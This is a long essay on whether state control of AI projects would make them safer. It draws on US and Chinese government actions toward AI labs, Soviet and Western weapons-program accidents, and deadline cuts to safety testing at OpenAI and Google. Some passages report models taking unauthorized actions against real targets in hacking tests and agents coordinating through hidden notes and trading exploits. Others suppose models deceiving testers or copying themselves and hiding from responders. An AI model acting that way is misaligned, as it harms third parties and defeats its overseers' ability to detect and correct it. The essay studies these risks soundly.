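Still, a chain of command can carry orders to stop as well as orders to continue. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, and it complied. No one could give such an order to a dozen competing AI companies today and expect all of them to obey at once.

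### What outside testing finds, and what central control could add

Outsiders have recently found behavior in AI models that a closed project might have missed or kept secret. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave two American models internet access during hacking tests. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

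Companies also tell each other about failures. Nolan describes a talk that two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. In tests of an unreleased model, AI agents that were struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another and eventually traded partial exploits on a kind of message board. Any developer can now look for the same behavior. In a classified project, such a talk would need official permission, and officials would have good reason to refuse if they thought a rival was looking for weaknesses to attack.

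A secret project could admit testers from allied countries, but the precedent is discouraging. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, but Congress still cut Britain off from American atomic secrets in 1946.

Cleared testers have some advantages over public ones. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has run more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also give the office versions with weaker safeguards, which they would be unlikely to give the public, and newer agreements allow testing in classified settings. But cleared testers cannot go to a newspaper if a general or a chief executive ignores a bad result.

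Private laboratories also restrict complaints by staff. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that laboratories were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. A takeover would replace these restrictions with ones backed by criminal law.

In the model used earlier, a takeover can lower the monthly chance that a rival finishes first by ending competition at home, and good defenses can lower the risk of attack. But secrecy lowers the productivity of safety work, *k*, because fewer people look for faults. The accident risk that the developer accepts depends only on the ratio between *k* and the combined monthly risk of losing the race or being attacked.

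| Situation | Combined monthly risk (*h* + *g*) | *k* | Months of safety work | Accident risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | 0.06 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 23% |
| Takeover halves the pressure and keeps outside testers | 0.03 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13% |
| Takeover halves the pressure, secrecy halves *k* | 0.03 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 23% |
| Takeover alarms the rival, so the pressure stays the same, and secrecy halves *k* | 0.06 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 38% |

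*Invented figures, with a0 = 0.5 and L = 0, and with second place worth nothing.*

In the third row, the state-run project tests for almost twice as long as the companies did but ends up no safer. A minister who judged the takeover by testing time alone would wrongly conclude that it had worked. Supporters of central control hope for the outcome in the second row, but that requires a government to let outsiders into a project it took over partly to keep them out.

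### The powers Washington has used

As of late 2026, the American government has tried most forms of control over AI projects short of running a superintelligence project itself. Its sharpest conflict has been with Anthropic, which objected to the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act's reach depends on exactly what the government demands, and its ambiguities could help either side.

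Courts have not settled the question, because the administration apparently dropped that threat within days. Instead, according to Lawfare, it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned its products across the government. A judge in California later found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September a divided appeals court in Washington allowed a similar label under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

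The government acted faster through export law. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to a model unprecedented. Two weeks later the department exempted the foreign staff and some trusted partners for Mythos 5, and by July 1 it had lifted all the restrictions.

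The episode shows that Washington can already halt the use of an advanced model within days without taking ownership, and that a security order can shut out a developer's own staff, possibly including people who test the model for faults. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility in US policy undercuts safety and governance around the world.

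The government normally relies on developers to volunteer access to new models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), and Trump withdrew it because he worried it would slow American companies competing with China. In this case, foreign competition reduced the time available for review without any threat of attack.

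The administration has kept the details of the resulting framework secret. Company employees would reportedly have limited access to a model during the review. This could stop a developer from using an untested system internally, but it might also interrupt the developer's own safety tests. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wants a civilian agency to conduct the review, "where it can be seen and questioned".

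The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it decides when a model's hacking skills call for extra scrutiny and has its own uses for those skills. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all the models". The agency is already experimenting with a version of Mythos, partly to study how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks.

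The White House accord takes a more open approach. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on September 29, and in early December they agreed to deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board.

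Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that these pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding date to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the commitments legal force. Military projects tend to lose checks such as outside auditors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force behind the deadlines, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Intelligence and defense officials would therefore already be involved if the government's priorities changed.

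### Chinese state control, and the part played by fear of sabotage

China's government needs fewer new powers. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company would be very unlikely to defeat such a demand in court. The Communist Party has committees inside large technology companies, and the state holds small stakes, with special rights, in some of their subsidiaries. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travel to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them.

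None of this amounts to a state-run superintelligence project. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep releasing model weights for anyone to download, which is evidence against a complete takeover because a military command would be very unlikely to allow this for its most valuable systems. A secret project could still exist alongside these companies. Harris and Harris suggest that China's enormous announced spending on infrastructure might be the first step toward a national effort, but a government would also have ordinary economic reasons to spend that money.

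Fear of foreign sabotage explains little of what the American and Chinese governments have done. The American executive order came from alarm about models that can hack, and the export order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around Anthropic's safeguards. China's travel advice concerned secrets and arrests.

The closest thing to an exception is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June. It directs agencies to help willing companies with staff vetting and with physical and cyber security at data centers. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on. According to Government Executive (2026), the memorandum's main aims were to speed up military use of AI and to protect AI from foreign theft and manipulation. The clause about disabling systems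 covers AI that the military already uses, whereas sabotage threats under MAIM would target systems still in development.

That clause, which came four months after the quarrel with Anthropic began, also lists "commercial entity" before "adversary". The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work. This is the clearest case of an American government acting against an AI developer for fear of tampering, and the government suspected the developer itself.

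## Accidents in secret Soviet weapons programs under race pressure

The Soviet Union gave its most dangerous weapons work to the military and the secret police, hid it from its own citizens, and rushed it to catch up with the United States. The accidents that followed are some of the best evidence of how haste and secrecy affect safety, because much of the record became public after 1989. They are weaker evidence of how threats affect it, since fear of attack was only one of several reasons Soviet leaders had to hurry.

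### The American monopoly and Stalin's hurry

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet bomb project was a laboratory effort whose leaders were asking for 400 more staff. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that made it a crash program under Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for or mining uranium, as the Stanford historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

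Some Americans wanted to strike first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board held that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the passage for President Truman. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke publicly of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman rejected the idea, and it never became official policy. But Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that such thinking was surprisingly widespread in Washington at the time.

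It is hard to blame this talk for the haste of the first Soviet bomb, because the 1947 report was secret and Matthews and Anderson spoke a year after the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949. The threats Stalin could see before the test were less direct. During the Berlin crisis in July 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a nuclear signal, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

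Soviet intelligence also knew that the United States was trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. At the end of the war, General Groves had ordered the bombing of a uranium plant north of Berlin, and American troops had taken 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany assigned to Soviet occupation. These actions came closer to sabotaging the Soviet project than anything the public speeches proposed. But the project was short of uranium in 1945 because the Soviet Union had hardly looked for any, not because of American interference. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany.

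Stalin thought the next world war was probably twenty or thirty years away, and he began to doubt this only during the Korean War. According to Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, he feared that the United States would use its bomb to put pressure on him. He responded by refusing to compromise and by building his own bomb as fast as he could. In the terms used earlier, this was mostly race pressure, because the United States already had the bomb and Stalin was trying to catch up sooner.

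The government set a target date in 1946, and its scientists missed it by twenty months. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that they were under pressure to be quick, so they copied the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet spies had described. Copying a bomb that had worked also made failure less likely, and the scientists had reason to fear failure. Beria trusted them so little that when a physicist showed him plutonium, which is naturally warm, he suggested the man might just have heated a piece of metal.

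The pressure made people careful about whatever Beria might check. He checked whether the reactor ran and whether the bomb exploded, but there is no sign that he took the same interest in waste disposal.

### River dumping and an explosion at Mayak

The plutonium came from Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that some 70,000 prisoners reportedly helped to build. Its first reactor started in June 1948. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves an intensely radioactive liquid, which the plant kept in underground tanks. By 1949 the tanks were overflowing. *Plutonium's Fatal Attraction* (Brown, 2022) recounts that the plant's directors could have stopped production while workers built new tanks, but chose to dump the waste in the Techa, a slow, swampy river.

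About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river, which was the main source of drinking water for many of them, and nobody warned them. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that officials did not survey the damage until the summer of 1951. The 1,200 people of Metlino, seven kilometers downstream, received an average dose of 140 rem, several hundred times the normal annual dose from natural sources.

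The authorities moved 7,500 villagers away between 1953 and 1961, but *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) points out that the villagers had already received most of their dose by then. One study found 37 cases of leukemia along the river, compared with an expected 14 to 23. Later research, including *Protracted Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in the Extended Techa River Cohort* (Krestinina, Preston and colleagues, 2005), followed almost 30,000 residents and linked higher doses to more deaths from cancer.

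About 98 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, after the first successful bomb test, so the race to the first bomb doesn't explain most of the contamination. One bomb gave the Soviet Union little protection. It had enough plutonium for a second on November 1, 1949, and for a third on December 28, while the United States had nearly 300 bombs by the following June. A state that hurries to become invulnerable may find, as the Soviet Union did, that it still has to hurry after its first success.

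Secrecy also made the plant more dangerous for its own staff. According to Brown, security officers made workers memorize complicated blueprints and procedures and kept them ignorant of how the materials could harm them. She adds that managers saved money on training and radiation monitoring. Tens of thousands of temporary workers came to clean up spills or build new facilities. They often received the highest doses, but the plant did not monitor them, according to a Wilson Center account of Brown's research.

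The best-known accident at Mayak came in 1957, eight years after the first Soviet bomb. In 1953 the plant had opened a new store for liquid waste, where steel tanks stood in cooling water inside a concrete trench. Some of the monitoring instruments broke, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to go in and repair them. The tanks also leaked into the cooling water, and the plant could not clean enough of the contaminated water, so operators began cooling the tanks only part of the time.

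Then the cooling failed completely in a tank with no working monitors. The waste dried out and heated to about 350°C. On September 29, 1957, it exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT and threw a meter-thick concrete lid 25 meters.

The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. About 90% fell close to the tank, and the rest drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 1,100 people from the three nearest villages after a week or two, and about 9,000 others over the next two years. Many of the later evacuees had been eating contaminated food for months.

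There is no agreed death toll. The highest recorded dose that Cochran and colleagues found was about 100 roentgens, among the plant's guards, which can make people ill but rarely kills. Brown cites witnesses who described overcrowded hospitals and the deaths of young recruits, and says the fate of 92 percent of the cleanup crew is unknown. A study that followed residents for 57 years found a slightly raised risk of dying from cancer, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people who had also been exposed on the Techa.

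The 1957 explosion resulted from a shortage of treatment capacity and a design that put instruments where nobody could repair them. No particular deadline explains it, but managers kept the plant running after they knew about both problems, which suggests that they still put production first.

The Soviet government hid the accident for more than thirty years. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of an accident years earlier but had not made them public. Soviet officials released details in 1989. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) notes that Russia lifted the general secrecy over its nuclear weapons work in 1995 but has never declared how much weapons material it made.

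### The Nedelin rocket and the submarine K-19

By 1960 the Soviet Union was also behind in long-range missiles. Its only intercontinental missile, the R-7, took many hours to prepare and stood on a handful of exposed launch pads, where American bombers might have destroyed it before launch. A new missile, the R-16, used propellants that could stay in its tanks longer, but they were toxic and corrosive and caught fire on contact with each other. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the missile urgently, and the launch team hoped to fly it before November 7, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

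The crew fueled the first R-16 on October 23 at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan and soon found an electrical fault and a leak. Boris Chertok, a senior Soviet rocket engineer, writes in *Rockets and People* that the launch commission decided to repair the rocket with its tanks full. Draining them first was the safe course but would have caused a long delay. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, sat on a chair about 20 meters from the rocket while perhaps 200 people worked around it.

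About half an hour before the planned launch on October 24, a technician reset a control device, which started the engine of the rocket's second stage. The flame burst the full tanks of the first stage underneath. Most counts of the dead, who included Nedelin, range from 74 to 126. The Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and no Soviet publication described the disaster until 1989.

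The decision to save time delayed the program by more than three months, since the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961. The accident is also evidence on a common objection to the backfire argument, that leaders will take care when an accident would kill them as well as everybody else. In the earlier model, a developer who fears accidents more does more safety work. Nedelin was risking his own life and still skipped the most basic precaution. He probably thought the danger was small, as people in a hurry tend to do.

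The Soviet Union built the submarine K-19 under similar pressure. It was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, and the navy accepted it in November 1960, the same month its American equivalent, the USS *George Washington*, began its first patrol. K-19's captain, Nikolai Zateyev, wrote in a memoir included in Peter Huchthausen's *K-19* (2002) that the navy had rushed the boat into service with serious defects.

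On July 4, 1961, the Soviet submarine K-19 was in the North Atlantic when a pipe failed in the cooling system of one of its two reactors. The submarine had no permanent backup cooling system, so the crew built one by welding pipes together inside the reactor compartment, working in shifts without proper protection from radiation. The new system cooled the reactor, but eight of the crew died within about three weeks. Some accounts put the death toll at about 22 by including men who died over the next two years, though not all of those deaths were clearly caused by radiation.

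In October 1960 another nuclear submarine, K-8, had lost coolant in the Barents Sea, and its crew had also improvised a way to cool the reactor. K-19 still went to sea without a backup cooling system. The earlier warning came from within the navy, so secrecy from foreigners can't explain this failure. Fitting a backup would have delayed a submarine that the leadership wanted at once.

After the K-19 accident, doctors gave some of the survivors a false diagnosis of a nervous disorder to hide their radiation sickness, and the navy swore the crew to silence. The Soviet public heard about the accident only around 1990. The navy itself did eventually learn from it, and later submarines had permanent backup cooling.

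### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The anthrax outbreak that began in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) in early April 1979 involved great secrecy but, as far as is known, little deadline pressure. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The KGB took hospital records, but two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had found the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, he went to Sverdlovsk with a team of Americans and Russians and interviewed survivors and the families of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south from a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records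 showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2. The team concluded that the laboratory had released less than a gram of anthrax spores into the air that day.

They found records of 66 deaths. The official Soviet figure was 64, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, reported in *Biohazard* (1999) that a colleague who had been in the city put the death toll at 105. Alibek also gives the usual explanation of the leak, which is that a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note, but the supervisor did not record it in the official log, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. His account is secondhand, and it dates the accident to a Friday, while the weather records fit the following Monday. If his account is roughly right, the cause was a careless handover between shifts, which can happen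 in any factory.

Secrecy made the accident worse. Doctors first treated some patients for pneumonia because nobody had told them what they were facing. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest warning would have exposed an illegal program. Its leaders kept the secret more to hide that violation than to protect the program from attack. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

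### Windscale, Hanford and Castle Bravo

Democracies had accidents of the same kind, so the Soviet political system cannot be the whole explanation. On October 10, 1957, 11 days after the explosion at Mayak, workers at Windscale in northwest England found one of their two plutonium reactors on fire. Lorna Arnold's *Windscale 1957* (1992), the standard history, shows how Britain's hurry to make a hydrogen bomb had overloaded the plant. The government wanted to test the bomb before an international test ban could stop it. To increase the reactors' output, managers had thinned the metal casing around the fuel and loaded other materials that burned easily. The reactor's instruments were also in the wrong places to detect overheating during the procedure that started the fire.

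The deadline at Windscale came from a possible arms control agreement. Nobody was threatening to attack the site, but the deadline affected the British program in much the same way as a known date of attack would have. A government that expects a ban on AI development might also hurry to finish before it takes effect.

Later estimates of cancer deaths from the Windscale fire range from about 30 to more than 100. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report for 30 years because he feared it would damage negotiations with Washington over nuclear cooperation. But officials banned the sale of local milk within days, so children took in less radioactive iodine. People living downwind of Mayak received no public warning and ate the contaminated 1957 harvest.

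Mayak followed the pattern set by the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Hanford's engineers drilled wells for liquid radioactive waste, flushed cooling water into the Columbia River and put the worst waste in single-walled steel tanks meant to last ten years. By Brown's account, the plant's scientists soon found that the radioactivity gathered in hot spots and built up in fish. Its managers still made no major changes for thirty years. Hanford's neighbors were luckier than Mayak's because the Columbia is much larger and faster than the Techa, and because the government had already cleared several towns from the site.

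Hanford's largest releases into the air also came from haste. Used reactor fuel becomes much less radioactive if workers leave it for a few months before dissolving it. In the rush to make plutonium in 1944 and 1945, Hanford cut this wait short, and nearly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine went up its chimneys by the end of 1947. In December 1949, three months after Washington learned of the Soviet bomb, the plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies more. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium plants from a distance so it could find the Soviet ones. The public learned of this experiment, known as the Green Run, in 1986.

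The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, on March 1, 1954, went wrong mainly because its designers mistakenly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not react. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. The commanders also went ahead with the test knowing that the winds had become less favorable. Fallout reached more than 200 people in the Marshall Islands, who waited two or three days for evacuation, and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

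American officials tried to say little about the accident, but the boat sailed home to Japan with radioactive ash on its deck. Japanese scientists published their analysis of the ash, and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, used their results to work out why the bomb had produced so much fallout. Public alarm after the tests of 1954 greatly strengthened campaigns against nuclear testing. Because outsiders could examine this accident, it changed policy in a way that the hidden accidents at Mayak could not.

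### Fear of attack and the other reasons for haste

| Case | Haste from fear of attack | Haste from rivalry, prestige or targets | Faults in design or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techa dumping, 1949–51 | Some, mostly fear of American pressure | Strong: plutonium production | Too few waste tanks |
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Little | Some: production continued despite known faults | Monitors that nobody could repair |
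| R-16 rocket, 1960 | Strong: existing missiles were exposed | Strong: the November anniversary | Unsafe control sequence |
| K-19, 1961 | Some: submarines can survive a first strike | Strong: catching up with the US Navy | No backup cooling |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None known | Little known | Missing filter |
| Windscale, 1957 | Little | Strong: a bomb before a test ban | Poorly placed instruments |
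| Hanford's iodine, 1944–47 | Some: fear of a German bomb | Strong: the wartime schedule | No effective filters |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Some: the Soviet hydrogen bomb program | Strong: the arms race | Wrong estimate of the yield |

*The entries are judgments from the histories of each case, and several could be argued either way.*

Haste contributed to most of these accidents, and it was most closely tied to fear of attack in the rocket disaster. But people there feared an attack on the country, which the new missile was supposed to deter. The backfire argument depends on a different fear, that an enemy will destroy the project itself before it is finished. There is no good evidence in any of the eight cases that this fear led managers to cut corners. China's 1964 decision to test its bomb without waiting for backup plants is a closer match, but no known accident followed.

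A defender of the argument could reply that the source of the pressure hardly affects how people do the work. A plant director with a deadline for producing plutonium will treat full waste tanks the same way whether Stalin set the deadline because he feared American bombers or because he wanted to impress the world. That seems right, and it matches the earlier model. But it also means that removing a threat of attack would have made little difference in most of these cases, because the rivalry would have kept the pressure on.

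These cases show well enough how haste leads to an accident, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does, because historians have written much more about projects that ended in disaster than about hurried, secret projects that ended safely. Both superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons under intense pressure, and no weapon ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Accidents were also common in Soviet civilian industry, where fear of an American attack was not a factor. Measuring how much haste adds to the risk would require a list of comparable projects with and without time pressure, including those that had no accidents, and secrecy has made such a list impossible to compile.

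### What secrecy kept other people from learning

The evidence on concealment is stronger, because in some cases we know who needed a lesson and did not get it. In 1975 part of the core melted in the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad. The reactor could produce plutonium as well as electricity, and it belonged to the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons program. Brown recounts that investigators traced the accident to a design flaw and advised several changes. The ministry did not make them, and did not tell the Ministry of Energy, which was running reactors of the same type. In 1986 one of those reactors, at Chernobyl, exploded when its operators tried to shut it down.

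The operators at Chernobyl had also switched off safety systems for a test, so they might have caused an accident even with better information. But they did not know the most important fact at that moment, which was that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Feynman had found the same kind of ignorance at Oak Ridge, but he explained the danger to the people there, whereas no one explained this one to the Chernobyl operators.

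Concealment also delayed the spread of medical knowledge. Soviet doctors had been examining people from the Techa villages since 1951, but foreign scientists could not use the results for about forty years. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how Russian, American and European researchers then followed about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 local residents. Their findings have improved international estimates of the danger from plutonium and from long-term exposure to low doses of radiation. American funding for the joint work ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so conflict between governments has again made it harder to learn from Mayak.

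People inside a secret program can share lessons from accidents, as the eventual changes to Soviet submarines show. But secrecy makes sharing slower and less reliable, because someone has to decide who needs to know, and that person may not see that an accident involving one design matters for another. Scattered AI projects under military control would have the same problem. If a model at one site learned to deceive its testers, teams at other sites might not hear about it in time. Two rival countries would probably tell each other nothing, even if both were training similar models with the same fault.

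### The physical limits on these accidents

All of these accidents had a physical limit. Some stopped by themselves, while others needed people to act. K-19's crew had to cool their reactor, and the staff at Windscale put out their fire with water and by cutting off its air, but each reactor held a limited amount of fuel. The Mayak tank held a fixed amount of waste, and the radioactivity on the ground fell to a tenth of its original level within three years. The rocket burned until its propellant was gone. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak in Sverdlovsk ended about six weeks after the leak without anyone having to admit its cause. The Soviet government's slow and dishonest reactions harmed many people's health but did not allow the accidents to keep growing.

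A weapon that can spread by itself is a closer comparison with AI. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, after a research ship passed near an island where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. Ten people caught the disease and three died. Some experts, relying partly on a statement by a retired Soviet general, think an open-air weapons test infected a scientist on the ship, but others think the source may have been natural. The authorities quarantined the town and vaccinated almost everyone in it within weeks. They kept the outbreak secret from other countries, and it became widely known only in 2002.

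The authorities in Aralsk contained the outbreak despite the secrecy because they recognized the disease at once and already had a vaccine. People responding to a misaligned AI system might have neither advantage. The system could copy itself to other computers, and it might hide its activity from the people looking for it. Soviet officials waited a week before warning the villages nearest the Mayak explosion. A government that waited that long to warn anyone about a misaligned AI system could lose its only chance to stop it.

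The harm at Mayak fell mostly on villagers who had no influence over the plant, and its directors had much more to fear from missing a target than from polluting a river. A loss of control over a very powerful AI system, by contrast, would endanger the leaders who ordered the work. This difference is hopeful because it gives those leaders a reason for caution that Mayak's directors lacked, provided they take the danger more seriously than Nedelin did.

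## Which safety practices are cut first when time is short

The managers at Mayak neglected the precautions that Beria did not check. An AI developer in a hurry could do the same, because safety work consists of separate jobs, some much easier to drop than others. The harm from rushing depends on which jobs the developer drops.

All the evidence about AI developers concerns commercial deadlines, such as a launch date or a competitor's new model. There is no public case of a developer cutting safety work because it feared an attack.

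### Which jobs hold up a release

A company short on time is more likely to cut a safety practice if the release has to wait for it, because cutting it allows an earlier release. The cut is even more likely if nobody outside the company would notice.

| Safety work | Usual time | Does a release wait for it? | Who notices if the developer skips it | Exposure to a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Days if automated, months if they use volunteers | Yes | Staff, and careful readers of the safety report | Medium: the slow tests go first |
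| Long-running tests of behavior | Weeks to months | Yes | Almost nobody | High |
| Outside testing | Days to weeks | Usually | The testers | High: they get less time |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Months to years | Rarely | The researchers | Low for one deadline, higher over many |
| Monitoring of internal use | Weeks to set up, then continuous | No | Almost nobody | Medium |
| Documentation | Days to weeks | Only if a law or policy requires it | Everyone | High for lateness, low for omission |
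| Staged release | Weeks to months | It is itself a delay | Customers and rivals | High |
| Security | Months to years | Rarely | Nobody, until a theft | Low for one deadline, higher over many |

*The times and ratings are judgments based on what developers publish, and companies differ.*

In long-running behavioral tests, a model works on realistic tasks while testers look for deception or unauthorized actions. These tests are especially vulnerable to cuts because the report from a short test looks much like the report from a long one. Suppose a model has a fault that shows up, on average, once in 60 days of testing. Six months of testing would have a 95 percent chance of finding it, but one week would have only an 11 percent chance.

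Testing many copies at once makes up for some of the lost time. Twenty-six copies tested for a week provide as much machine time as one copy tested for six months, so they would find this fault about as often. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But extra copies don't help if a fault appears only after weeks of continuous work, or if nobody has thought to look for it.

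Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Some are sets of questions that a computer can mark quickly. Others are slower trials that compare volunteers who attempt a task with the model's help to volunteers who attempt it without. A developer short of time can run only the quick tests and still truthfully announce that it tested the model.

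Developers rarely delay a release for alignment research, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) or better security. They cut this work gradually, by taking away its staff and computers for a few weeks at each deadline.

Monitoring internal use means watching what a company's own staff and AI agents do with its models. It doesn't delay a release, but it can slow research, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it works. There is also more to watch than before. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person.

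### Testing time at OpenAI and documents at Google

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said the company should be getting more cautious as models improved.

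Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a week-long test would probably have missed them. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That answer is reasonable for sets of questions that a computer can mark, but weaker for tests that depend on people having time to think of new things to try.

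The article also said that OpenAI had not fully kept a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Fine-tuning is extra training on specialized material, and someone planning a biological attack might use it to make a model more helpful. These tests are slow because the developer must first collect the material and train the model. Within days of the article, OpenAI updated its safety policy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the policy no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. According to Fortune (2025), he was glad overall about the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". This fits the prediction well, since OpenAI kept the quick tests and dropped the requirement for a slow one.

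Outside testers also had little time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have shown the model to be more capable. METR disclosed this only when the model was already being released.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date in May. A person quoted in the article said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The tests did take place, but it is unclear what result could have stopped the launch.

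Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published a card of a few pages about three weeks later, and several outside specialists complained that the card had too little information to judge the risks. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international promise of openness it had made in Seoul the year before.

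A late model card doesn't prove that the tests behind it were late or poor. Anyone could see that Google's card was missing, so criticism started within weeks and Google published more. Politicians also wrote a letter about it, which they would not have done over a test that Google had quietly shortened.

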